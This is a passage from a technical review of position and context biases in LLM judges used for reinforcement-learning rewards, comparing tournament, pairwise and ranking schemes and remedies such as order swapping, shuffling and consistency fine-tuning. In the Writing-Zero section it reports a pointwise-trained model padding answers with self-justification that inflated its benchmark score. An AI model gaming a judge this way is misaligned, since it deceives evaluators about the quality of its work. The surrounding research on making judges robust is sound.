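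To offset slot bias, ArenaRL has the judge score each pair it compares in both orders and adds the two scores. If the judge favours one slot by a fixed amount, each answer gets that bonus once and it cancels. Comparing every possible pair this way would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues use a tournament. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last answer, which GRPO normalises as usual.

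In a tournament, an answer's rank can depend on the draw even if the judge never makes a mistake. In a random knockout draw of eight answers, the second-best answer meets the best in the first round with probability 1/7 and in the second round with probability 2/7, so it is eliminated before the final with probability 3/7. If it loses in the first round, it can finish no higher than fifth, and its advantage is negative.

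To avoid this, ArenaRL first compares each answer with an anchor, the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next word. The results set the seeding for a knockout, which pairs the top seed with the bottom seed. For eight answers, the seeding and knockout take 14 matches, half as many as a full round-robin, which compares every pair of answers.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with five such schemes and tested them on 250 travel-planning requests. Two outside models compared each plan with a baseline plan. The win rate was 16.4% before this training. It rose to 27.8% when the ranks came from the anchor alone, 30.2% with a randomly drawn double-elimination tournament, 32.5% with the seeded knockout and 32.9% with the round-robin. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small gaps between the tournaments are not good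 evidence that seeding helped. The experiment also didn't include a single knockout with a random draw, which would have been the most direct control.

### What ArenaRL's gains show

With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on the travel requests, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise in separate scores described in the previous section.

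However, ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while the pointwise judge scored only the answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was also one of the two models that evaluated the results. Those models' verdicts matched human evaluations 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned to score well with one judge.

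On research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and pointwise GRPO won 25.2%. These rates count only tasks that ended in a valid answer, which were 99% of ArenaRL's tasks and 17% of GRPO's. Much of the practical improvement came from the agent finishing its work before it ran out of space for text. On ordinary writing tasks, which don't depend on tools the way research tasks do, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

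### Repeated tournaments

Tournament-GRPO relies on repeated tournaments instead of seeding. The model in training writes eight research reports for a question. The program shuffles them, divides them into pairs or groups of four, and asks a judge to pick one winner from each pair or two from each group of four. Each winner earns one point and goes on to the next round. After one or more tournaments, the program rescales the total points so that the highest total becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

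In a single tournament of pairs, the eight reports earn 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. If they all follow the required format, their advantages are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 twice and −0.83 four times. The second-best report gets −0.83 if it meets the best one in the first round. Running three tournaments makes this much less of a problem, because the chance that the two meet in the first round of all three is 1 in 343.

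If the judge is accurate, the second-best report always advances from a group of four with two winners, because at most one report in the group is better. But the best and second-best reports then earn the same number of points, and the judge has to read four long reports in one prompt.

With only one tournament per question, where luck should matter most, groups of four did better than pairs. On a benchmark of research tasks they scored 48.79 against 42.40 after the first pass through the training data, and 53.14 against 50.20 after the second. More tournaments did not bring a steady improvement, though:

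| Tournaments per question | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Groups of four, first pass | Groups of four, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Scores vary by up to 9 points from one row to the next instead of rising steadily down each column. If chance were the main problem, they should rise, because repetition reduces its effect. Zixuan Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation.

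Comparing all 28 pairs removes the element of chance in which answers are paired, but it scored 46.25 and 50.57, below the best tournaments. The description of that baseline doesn't mention shuffling, so the two methods may also have differed in how they handled order. The best pointwise methods reached 42.79 after the first pass and 50.71 after the second.

When a different model evaluated first-pass checkpoints, the versions that had used one to four tournaments in groups of four scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ahead of the full comparison at 35.5 and the best pointwise method at 33.5. This supports the method as a whole, but not the first evaluator's ranking of its versions. Three tournaments had scored about 6 points below one tournament under that evaluator, and the two were almost level under the new one.

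The judge's prompt ends with a sample reply that names candidate 1 as the winner, so a judge that tends to copy the sample would favour the first slot. Shuffling the candidates prevents the same report from benefiting every time, but the preference would still add noise.

### Comparing every pair

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of rollouts for a prompt during training. Its judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, reads two answers, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. Training then combines the scores, with adjustments that encourage shorter answers. The recipe follows *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), in which NVIDIA trained the judge on each example in both orders.

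When an answer's score is averaged over its pairings with every other answer, it reflects contrast with the average of all the others, which GRPO's normalisation removes exactly, as the previous section showed. The normalisation doesn't remove a judge's preference for the first slot. If a program always puts the lower-numbered answer first, then in a group of eight, answer 1 comes first in all seven of its pairs and answer 8 in none. A judge that preferred the first slot would raise answer 1's score in all seven. Over many groups this bias evens out only if the numbering is random.

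### One member of the group as the reference

Writing-Zero needs only one comparison per answer. For each prompt, Jia and colleagues pick one answer from the group as the reference, and a judge scores every answer against it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and any other answer gets −1, with no further normalisation.

The choice of reference strongly affects the rewards in any single update. With the four essays worth 9, 7, 5 and 3, the second-best gets +1 if the reference is the 5 or the 3. It gets −1 if the reference is the 9, or if it is the reference itself, because it can't beat itself. If the reference is the 9, all four essays get −1.

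To deal with such cases, Jia and colleagues discard a prompt if its advantages are too lopsided, meaning the absolute value of their average exceeds 0.6. In the essay example, this removes only the case where the reference is the 9. Over the other three references, the average advantages are +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1. The method therefore gets the ranking right on average, but a good answer can still get the wrong sign in one update because of the answers it happened to be compared with.

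Jia and colleagues don't say whether the reference came first or second in the prompt. If its position was fixed, a judge's preference for one position would make the comparison harder or easier for every answer equally. If its position varied from one answer to the next, that preference would favour some answers over others.

Writing-Zero compares this method with ordinary GRPO using a pointwise reward model, starting both from Qwen3-32B-Base. On the paper's own writing test, the model trained on comparisons scored 3.84 and the model trained on pointwise scores 2.83. On a public benchmark, the model trained on pointwise scores did better, with 8.87 against 8.29. But it had begun to produce unreadable text, and it padded its answers with an average of 417 units of self-justification, against 58 for the model trained on comparisons. Some of this evidently raised its score on the public benchmark.

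The result is surprising because the comparison judge was less accurate than the pointwise model. On creative writing, it agreed with known preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the pointwise model. A reward that is hard to exploit may be more useful in training than one that is more accurate on a fixed test. But the two runs also differed in the kind of judge, the conversion of scores into advantages and the discarding of lopsided prompts, so comparison may not explain the whole result.

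The difference was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to write. People compared 166 pairs of texts and preferred the comparison-trained model's text in 28, the pointwise-trained model's in 18, and neither in 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance.

### The methods in one setup

*RankBuffer* offers the best comparison between these methods, because it trained Qwen3-8B with each of them, using the same judge and the same 1,000 questions. Its own method keeps an ordered list of earlier answers for each question, which starts with four answers from a public dataset. The judge reads the list, from worst to best, along with one new answer, and outputs the new answer's position. If several new answers get the same position, the judge ranks them in one prompt. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

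In the first step, the judge sees each new answer in a separate prompt, with the same stored answers in the same order. A judge that tended to place everything too high would therefore affect all the new answers in much the same way. An answer's neighbours from the group are used only in the second step.

The table gives the average over four benchmarks and the number of requests to the judge during training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The two RRC methods come from the work by Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced in the opening section.

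| Method | What the judge compares | Average score | Requests (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing (pointwise scores) | 53.06 | 31 |
| DAPO | Nothing (pointwise scores) | 53.44 | 31 |
| RRC-AGR | Each answer with seven fixed answers | 51.61 | 219 |
| Pairwise ranking | Every pair | 56.38 | 103 |
| Tournament-GRPO | Pairs, in three tournaments | 56.82 | 84 |
| RankBuffer | Stored answers, then close rivals | 57.27 | 37 |
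| ArenaRL | Pairs, in a seeded tournament | 57.47 | 101 |
| RRC-SCR | Every pair | 57.71 | 104 |

Every method that compared answers from the same group beat the best pointwise method by about 3 to 4 points. RRC-AGR, the only comparative method that didn't beat every pointwise method, used only fixed references. This may not be a fair test of RRC-AGR, because the references came from an outside dataset, while the original method samples them from a model. Even so, the result shows that comparison alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

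The differences among the group methods are harder to interpret. Pairwise ranking and RRC-SCR both compare every pair, yet their scores differ by 1.3 points, the largest gap between any two group methods. The benchmarks also used the training judge as the evaluator, which could favour any method that fits the model closely to that judge's preferences.

Part of the gain may come from using ranks rather than from comparing answers. Near the end of training, the pointwise methods often gave several answers in a group almost the same advantage, while RankBuffer spread the advantages evenly. A developer could also turn pointwise scores into ranks, but that would not order answers with identical scores.

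### The best of a bad group

A drawback of ranking is that one answer always comes first, even when all of them are poor. Sen Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM may give a high score to the best of four poor translations. If all four were in English when the prompt asked for German, a pointwise judge that checks the language could give them all zero, and GRPO would then make no update. A judge that has to rank them would still put one first, and training would encourage the model to write more like it.

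GRPO itself has a milder form of this problem, since it subtracts the group's mean even from pointwise scores. Rank rewards make it worse because they ignore how much the answers differ. Evenly spaced ranks always give four answers advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the answers are the essays worth 9, 7, 5 and 3 or differ only trivially. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation no longer helps, because the ranks don't record the size of the gaps.

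Relative rewards also can't show whether a model is improving. Each tournament has a winner, so the average reward stays much the same however good the answers become. Zixuan Yang and colleagues therefore had to measure progress with outside tests.

A developer can add a pointwise reward for requirements that every answer should meet. Tournament-GRPO and RankBuffer add one for following the required format, and OpenPipe explains how to add other independent rewards to RULER's scores. This helps when some answers meet the requirement and others don't. If every answer fails, the added reward is the same for each and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the highest-scoring answer still gets a positive advantage.

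### Does any run isolate order or neighbours?

No comparison described here trains two models that differ only in the order in which the judge read the answers. ArenaRL always used both orders and Tournament-GRPO always shuffled, and neither has a control run without that step. In the common setup, every group method in the table except RankBuffer randomised the presentation order. Only ArenaRL also judged each match in both orders, and it finished only 0.65 points ahead of Tournament-GRPO. That hints that randomising the order may be enough, but the two tournaments also differ in other ways.

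An ablation in *RankBuffer* comes closest to testing the effect of neighbouring answers. It kept the first step, in which the judge places each new answer among the stored ones, but removed the second, in which the judge sees new answers together in one prompt. New answers in the same interval were therefore tied at the same average rank. The benchmark average fell from 57.27 to 54.34, so letting the judge compare close rivals seems to have done more good than harm overall. But because removing the step also created ties, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from seeing the neighbours and how much from having a complete order. It also doesn't show how much better the result would have been without any context effects.

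That second step may have its own order effect. The judge has to list the answers' ID numbers from worst to best, and the sample reply in the prompt lists them in the order the program supplied them. If the judge is biased towards the sample's order, later answers will get higher ranks. Frohmann and colleagues found a related effect when they changed the placeholder grades in their answer form.

A direct test would train several copies of the same starting model with the same judge, using a fixed answer order for some, a random order for others and scores averaged over many orders for the rest. It would need repeated runs, because the Tournament-GRPO results vary so much. Anyone who runs ArenaRL could start with a smaller test. Its judge already scores each pair in both orders, so they could use the training logs to calculate how often swapping the order changes the winner, and whether this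 happens more often as the model's answers become more alike.

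## Trials of remedies applied at judging time

Contests and interviews often draw lots for the running order to guard against order effects. The draw stops anyone from arranging a favourable slot and gives every candidate the same chance of following the strongest one, but it doesn't reduce the harm to whoever does. The German grant programme already assigned its interview slots more or less at random, and a yes for one student still cut the next student's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points. When Radbruch and Schiprowski shuffled the candidates again in a simulation, the effect stayed the same.

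### What an interview panel can do

In early 2023 the grant programme's workshop organisers added a warning about the contrast effect to their usual briefing for evaluators, with a summary of the findings and advice on how to counteract it. The effect did not shrink measurably. Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the briefing can't have halved it, but their comparison with earlier years is too imprecise to show this. The 95% interval runs from an effect 6.6 points stronger to one 4.8 points weaker, and the whole effect was only about 5.5 points. A light briefing probably does little, but these data don't rule out a useful gain.

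Their second proposal uses the finding that similar candidates affect each other more. A simple program picks a random candidate to go first, then keeps adding whichever remaining candidate least resembles the one just placed. In a simulation, this cut the average effect of the previous vote by about 40% when the program compared candidates on gender, field of study, migration background and parents' education, and by about 20% when it compared them on gender alone. The method requires almost no resources, but nobody has tried it in real interviews. The simulation assumes that a dissimilar predecessor would have the same small effect under a planned order as under a random one.

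A panel can also collect more ratings. Each applicant now gets three, and Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate that halving the effect of earlier candidates on the final decision would take about ten. The effect shrinks slowly because the standard deviation of an average falls only with the square root of the number of items averaged. In their simulation, one of each applicant's ratings has no predecessor, so three ratings involve two predecessors and ten involve nine. The average quality of nine random predecessors varies about half as much as the average quality of two.

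Since ten interviews per applicant would be expensive, they suggest instead that the software flag any rating that followed an unusually strong or weak candidate and also decided the outcome. The committee would then discuss that applicant again or arrange another interview. They don't estimate how many decisions this would correct.

A language model can judge the same batch of answers afresh in a different order, which an interviewer who has already met twelve students can't do. Most remedies for LLM judges rely on this, and the developer can repeat the judging as often as they are willing to pay for it.

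### Swapping a pair

With two answers, the developer asks twice and swaps the answers the second time. Gondara and colleagues show how this separates the judge's opinion from its slot preference. They code a verdict as +2 if the first answer is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if the second answer is better. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and $b$ its preference for the first slot. The verdict is then $v_1 = q + b$ when A comes first and $v_2 = -q + b$ when A comes second, so

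$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

If the judge rates A much better when A comes first (+2) and rates the two answers equal when A comes second (0), $q$ and $b$ are both 1. These values indicate a slight preference for A and an equally strong bias toward whichever answer comes first.

The calculation assumes equal steps between verdicts, and it fails near the ends of the scale. With $q = 2$ and $b = 1$, the first verdict should be +3, but the scale stops at +2, so the formula underestimates both $q$ and $b$. Gondara and colleagues applied it to 500 candidates for each of three judges. DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favored the second slot, but their verdicts still tracked quality. Nemotron's verdicts were determined mostly by a strong preference for the first slot.

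Removing a slot preference doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability with each verdict, and found that all of them favoured one slot. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removed that preference and doubled the cost, but on 439 pairs it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. A modest gain would be expected if the slot affects only close pairs and corrects some verdicts while making others wrong. The same tests found no slot preference in ordinary LLM judges released in 2026, but GPT-5.2's rankings showed that a judge with almost no average preference can still change individual verdicts when the order changes.

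Many developers keep a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise record a tie, rather than averaging the two results. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), this rule raised agreement between Gemini Flash and human raters by 4.7 points on the chat evaluation MT-Bench. For Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, the gains were between 0.7 and 3.0 points and could be due to chance. On a set of adversarial pairs from another benchmark, LLMBar, the rule lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it replaced correct verdicts with ties.

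The tie rule loses information that an average keeps. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. The average, 65%, still favours A, but the tie rule discards both verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the two orders produced contradictory verdicts, which the tie rule would discard, for 25% of 1,120 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

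Swapping every pair may be unnecessary if a developer can estimate the slot preference from a sample. *DIAL* (2026) does this by adding a term for display order to the formula that reward models use for the probability that one answer beats another:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j + b)$$

where $b$ is the advantage of coming first (negative if the judge prefers the second slot). It's cheaper, but a single $b$ per judge can correct only a preference that is much the same for every pair. Vardasbi and colleagues found that one model can favour the first slot in some pairs and the second in others.

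### Averaging several orders

When a prompt contains more than two answers, the corresponding remedy is to have the judge score them in several random orders and average each answer's scores. The effect of order on a score averages to zero over all possible orders, so averaging over enough shuffles removes most of it.

Rotating eight answers so that each occupies each slot once balances their positions, but answer 5 still comes straight after answer 4 in seven of the eight orders and comes first in the other. If the judge contrasts each answer with the one before it, rotation hardly reduces the effect. With independent random orders, each answer usually has a different predecessor from one order to the next.

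Frohmann and colleagues measured the gain from averaging scores over ten random orders with untrained Qwen3-4B, and compared it with two fixes that need less computation. In the table, quality runs from 0 to 1, and overlap is the share of passages that pass a cutoff in both of two shuffles. The last column shows how often the choice of best and worst answers for training data changed. For the last row, they compared two ten-order averages.

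| Remedy | Search: ranking quality | Search: overlap | Answers: quality of top choice | Answers: training pair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 44% | 0.655 | 87.7% |
| Logit calibration | 0.372 | 43% | 0.657 | 87.4% |
| Round-robin partitioning | 0.422 | 44% | 0.658 | 87.8% |
| Ten orders averaged | 0.465 | 71% | 0.716 | 63.6% |

Averaging helped on every measure, including a third task in which another model answers questions from the highest-scoring passages. That model's answers changed between shuffles 15.7% of the time, down from 22.1%. But averaging cost ten times as much, and nearly two thirds of the training pairs still changed. With GPT-5.4 and a single order, only 48.9% changed. Averaging reduces the noise in each score, but when several answers are almost equally good, even a little noise can change which one scores highest.

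Always using the same order would make the results repeatable without extra computation, but Frohmann and colleagues point out that this only selects one of many possible results without showing the others. They also found that the obvious fixed order for search, the order in which the search engine returned the passages, was not consistently the best.

### Shuffling or just asking again?

Part of the benefit of asking a judge several times comes from averaging out randomness in its output, not from varying the order of the answers. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of about 1,700 questions. The correct answer got the highest score on 71.7% of questions with one call per answer, and on 81.5% when the scores from eight calls were averaged. Each prompt contained only one answer, so order and neighbouring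 answers can't explain the gain. Much of it may come from breaking ties, which counted as mistakes and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Three calls gave about 70% of the gain.

A fair test of shuffling therefore has to compare it with repeating the same prompt. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*. Self-consistency means giving a model the same task several times and combining the results. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro grade search passages from 0 to 3, up to 15 times each, and ranked the passages by average grade. The table shows GPT-4o's ranking quality (nDCG@10, as a percentage) on legal searches with 90 passages each.

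| How GPT-4o read the passages | Graded once | Average of 15 grades |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| 30 per prompt, same prompts each time | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| 30 per prompt, same batches in new orders | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| 30 per prompt, new batches each time | 43.8 | 51.3 |

Repeating identical prompts gives an improvement of 3.5 points, and drawing new batches each time raises the improvement to 7.5 points. Joint scoring started slightly behind pointwise scoring but finished well ahead, and it used 45 calls per search while pointwise scoring used 1,350. Even one round of pointwise scoring takes 90 calls.

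Korikov and colleagues suggest that the varied prompts produce more varied opinions, which makes an average more informative. Single joint scores may also simply be noisier and so gain more from averaging. The advantage was not universal. On the same legal searches, Claude 3 Sonnet reached 43.5 with repeated pointwise scoring and at best 41.3 with repeated batches of 30.

Averaging also did not fix the problems caused by overly long prompts. When one prompt held all 90 passages, the models could hardly tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near its end. Averaging over fifteen shuffles raised GPT-4o's score on the legal searches from 29.0 to 45.1, which was still below its score with smaller batches.

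Regrouping passages into new batches did better than reordering them within the same batches in 14 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and list length. This could mean that varying a passage's neighbours as well as its position helps. But the fixed batches also followed the search engine's ranking, with the most promising passages in one prompt and the least promising in another, and this arrangement causes a separate problem, discussed below.

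### What reshuffling leaves behind

However often a developer reshuffles a batch, each item keeps the same neighbours. Xie and Alanwar express this as a formula for how much an item's average score over $m$ random orders still varies from one batch to another:

$$V_N + \frac{G}{m}$$

Here $V_N$ is the variance due to membership and $G$ is the variance due to slot and order, including any order effect that differs between batches. Using more orders shrinks only the second term.

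Batch membership, meaning which answers are judged together, accounts for an estimated 17% of the variance that comes from context, averaged over five models and two tasks. Averaging scores over nine orders would therefore leave 0.17 + 0.83/9, or 26%, of that variance. Since flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance, about half of them should remain. Even with unlimited reshuffling, the share of flips that remain would not fall much below 41%.

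For the harm and grading tasks, Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge every batch in nine orders and took a majority vote on each item. They then counted how many decisions flipped between two random ways of dividing the items into batches. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the flips that a single order gave, five left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. For Qwen3-4B on harmful comments, using nine orders instead of one reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 6.9%.

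Majority voting ignores how far each probability is from the cutoff. If the judge gives a comment a 90% chance of being harmful in one order and 45% in two others, the majority verdict is harmless, but the average is 60%, which makes the verdict harmful. Averaging the probabilities over nine orders left 49–60% of the flips, slightly fewer than voting did. The difference was small because the membership effect limits both methods.

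For the same number of calls, a developer can get more consistent results by drawing new batches than by reordering one batch. In the main experiment, two majority votes, each taken over three different batches, disagreed on 7.6–13.7% of items, depending on the model and task. When each vote used three orders of one batch instead, they disagreed on 8.4–16.1%. New batches gave fewer disagreements in nine of the ten combinations of model and task and the same number in the tenth, although the two sets of runs used different hardware.

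Taking a majority vote over more batches does not reliably recover the verdict an item would get alone. Xie and Alanwar compared the majority verdict over fifteen random batches with the pointwise verdict, and the two differed for 8.4–17.8% of items. The average was 12.6%, against 16.0% for a single batch, so fifteen times the work removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. The vote settles on the verdict the judge typically gives an item in a batch, which for some items differs from the pointwise verdict.

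Batched and pointwise verdicts differ partly because batching makes a judge stricter or more lenient overall. When Xie and Alanwar moved the cutoff so that batched scoring passed as many items as pointwise scoring, the average disagreement fell to 10.4%. Pointwise verdicts are not always better, so this adjustment matters mainly to developers who switch to batches to save money and expect the same decisions as before.

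When all eight answers in a training group fit in one prompt, there is no other batch to draw, so the membership effect is the effect of being compared with the whole group. GRPO's normalisation cancels only part of that effect, and reshuffling can't remove the rest. A developer could vary which answers each one is compared with by showing the judge random subsets of the group, much as the repeated tournaments in Tournament-GRPO do.

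### Cheaper fixes that did little

Calibration adjusts a model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities, to remove any preference the model shows regardless of content. After a one-off setup, it needs no extra calls. In tests by Frohmann and colleagues, it left both the ranking and the decisions almost unchanged. This fits their finding that an item's slot and prompt explain less than a fifth of the instability in Qwen3-4B's search scores, since a correction that ignores content can't remove much more than that.

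Round-robin partitioning raised ranking quality from 0.370 to 0.422, but shuffling the passages still changed the selection as much as before. Without it, the judge grades a search engine's top 20 passages in one prompt, the next 20 in another, and so on. The judge has only four grades and tends to use them to separate the passages within each prompt, so a 2 among the best passages indicates a better passage than a 2 among the worst. Round-robin partitioning assigns passages to the prompts in turn, which gives each prompt a similar mixture and makes grades from different prompts roughly comparable.

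Telling the judge to adopt a personality is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues tried ten personalities, the high and low ends of five standard traits. Earlier good or poor passages affected an agreeable judge less than one with the ordinary prompt in all eight settings with each Llama 3 model, but in none of the eight with GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism came closest to a general remedy, reducing the effect in six of eight settings for each model. But with ten personalities tested, one could easily look good by chance. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the scores became more accurate, which matters because a judge that gave every passage the same grade would show no context effect.

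### A scored example is a neighbour too

Another idea is to show the judge the same scored answer to a different question before it scores each candidate. Every candidate then has the same neighbour, so the neighbour's influence remains but should be more nearly equal across candidates. The references and anchor rollouts in the training runs do something similar.

Lail and Markham tested whether adding a scored example to the prompt makes GPT-5.4 a more accurate judge. For each question, they picked another question at random from the same category, had the judge score one of its answers, and included that example in the prompt for all four candidates. With one call per candidate, an example of a good answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.4%, and an example of a bad answer raised it to 73.8%. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points. A good example from an unrelated category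 worked as well as one from the same category, which suggests that the example helps the judge use the scale but provides little information about the subject.

With eight calls per candidate, the gain from adding a bad example disappeared. Accuracy was 81.7% with the example and 81.5% without it. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in a mathematics answer, helped more, raising accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 points with eight.

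The experiment put each candidate in a separate prompt, so it doesn't show whether a fixed example would reduce context effects in joint scoring. A judge scoring answers jointly would still see the other answers, and would also have the example to compare them with.

### What the remedies cost for a group of eight

Pointwise scoring takes 8 calls, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56, and joint scoring in five orders takes only 5.

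Joint scoring takes more computation than the number of calls suggests, because each call contains all eight answers. Suppose the instructions and question take 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and each answer takes 500. A joint prompt is then 5,000 tokens, and running it in five different orders takes 25,000, about twice the 12,000 needed for pointwise scoring.

Many providers also discount text that stays the same at the start of every prompt. Xie and Alanwar report that this cached text costs at most a tenth of the normal price on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones. The last column of the table applies that discount to the instructions and the question but leaves out the initial cost of storing them.

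| Method | Calls | Times the judge reads each answer | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 1 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 14 | 112,000 | 61,600 |
| Joint, one order | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 4,100 |
| Joint, five orders | 5 | 5 | 25,000 | 20,500 |

With caching, pointwise scoring costs slightly less than a single joint prompt without caching (4,800 against 5,000). In general, pointwise scoring is less expensive when the cached price is below $1/k$ of the normal price for a batch of $k$ answers, or below 12.5% for eight answers. The shared text has to come before the answer and meet the provider's minimum length, which is between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

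The table excludes the judge's output tokens, which usually cost more each than input tokens. A judge that explains every verdict writes 56 explanations for the pairs and 8 for pointwise scoring. For joint scoring in five orders, it writes either 5 long explanations or 40 short ones.

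## Trials of judges trained or built to ignore neighbouring answers

The remedies described so far involve querying an unchanged judge more times. A developer who can train the judge, or change how it processes a prompt, can do the work of making it stable once instead of repeating it for every verdict. Training has so far reduced context effects without removing them. Some designs remove every effect of neighbouring answers, but they also prevent the judge from comparing answers.

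### A penalty for changing a score

In order-consistency fine-tuning, the method that Frohmann and colleagues propose, the model scores the same candidates in two random orders at each training step. Candidate $d$ gets the scores $s_1(d)$ and $s_2(d)$, which average $\bar{s}(d)$. Training then tries to reduce

$$\text{mean}_d\,\big(s_1(d) - y(d)\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \text{mean}_d\,\big(s_i(d) - \bar{s}(d)\big)^2$$

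where $y(d)$ is a target score. By default, the target comes from the same model before training, which scored the candidates in a single order. The first term keeps the new scores close to the targets. The second penalises any difference between the two orders, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose an answer has a target of 0.68 and gets 0.60 in the first order and 0.70 in the second. The first term is 0.08², or 0.0064. Both scores lie 0.05 from their average, so the second term is 0.0025 times $\lambda$.

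The second term can't work alone, because a model could bring it to zero by giving every answer a score of 0.5 in every order. Frohmann and colleagues report that a model trained without the first term does collapse into consistent scores unrelated to relevance. Removing the second term leaves ordinary fine-tuning.

They compared it with two simpler ways of using several orders. One averages the targets over ten orders before training starts. The other trains on shuffled orders and compares the score from each order with the same target. Shuffled training already contains a mild version of the penalty, because the average squared error over two orders equals

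$$(\bar{s} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

In the example, both sides come to 0.0034. The separate penalty lets a developer give disagreement between orders more weight.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. "Pairs reordered" is the share of candidate pairs that change places between two random orders. "Overlap" and "training pairs" mean the same as in the tests of averaging.

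| Training | Search: pairs reordered | Search: overlap | Answers: pairs reordered | Answers: quality of top choice | Answers: training pair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.9% | 66% | 33.3% | 0.684 | 86.9% |
| Targets averaged over ten orders | 13.0% | 74% | 22.8% | 0.693 | 72.4% |
| Shuffled orders | 12.9% | 76% | 22.3% | 0.696 | 70.7% |
| Order-consistency fine-tuning | 8.3% | 84% | 20.1% | 0.701 | 66.1% |

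The penalty gave the most stable results on both tasks without lowering quality, but it helped much more in search than in ranking answers. In ranking, shuffled orders alone accounted for about four fifths of the drop in changed training pairs, and two thirds of the pairs still changed.

Part of the reason may be that the penalty compares different orders of the same batch. On RewardBench-2, where all four answers fit in one prompt, the share of changed pairs fell from 76% for the untrained model to 36% for the trained one. The overall average implies that the trained model's share was still about 74% in the other four collections, where shuffling can also change which answers appear together in a prompt. Those collections also have more answers per request, so the change in grouping may not fully explain the difference.

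The training carried over to some changes of membership. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced passages in the search pool instead of shuffling them, their instability measure was 0.031 with the penalty and 0.099 with ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing passages can also move others to new slots, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of membership.

Scoring two orders roughly doubles the compute for each training step, but the trained judge needs only one call per batch. In search, its selections overlapped by 84% when it used one order, compared with 71% for the untrained model averaged over ten orders. For training pairs, averaging the untrained model over ten orders was still slightly better, with 63.6% of pairs changing. Averaging also made the trained judge more stable.

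The method needs little data. A judge trained with the penalty on 1,000 search queries was more stable than one trained on averaged targets for 30,000 queries. Targets from a stronger model improved the rankings but not their stability, so the stability seems to come from the penalty rather than from better targets.

### Rewards for giving the same verdict twice

Judges that write out their reasoning need a different method, because a verdict in words has no score that training can adjust directly. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the judge's verdicts in both orders of the two answers. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a pairwise judge a reward of 1 if it picked the better answer in both orders and 0 otherwise. A judge that always chose the first answer would get 0 under this rule, but would average one half if each verdict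 were rewarded separately.

The judges were versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 22,000 pairs of answers and tested on PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). In the table, a pairwise judge counts as right only if it picks the better answer in both orders, and the next column gives its flip rate. The pointwise judge counts as right if it gives the better answer the higher score. It can give both answers the same score, but its verdict cannot flip when the order changes.

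| Judge | PPE: right | PPE: flipped or tied | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: flipped or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, trained on one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders and the joint reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
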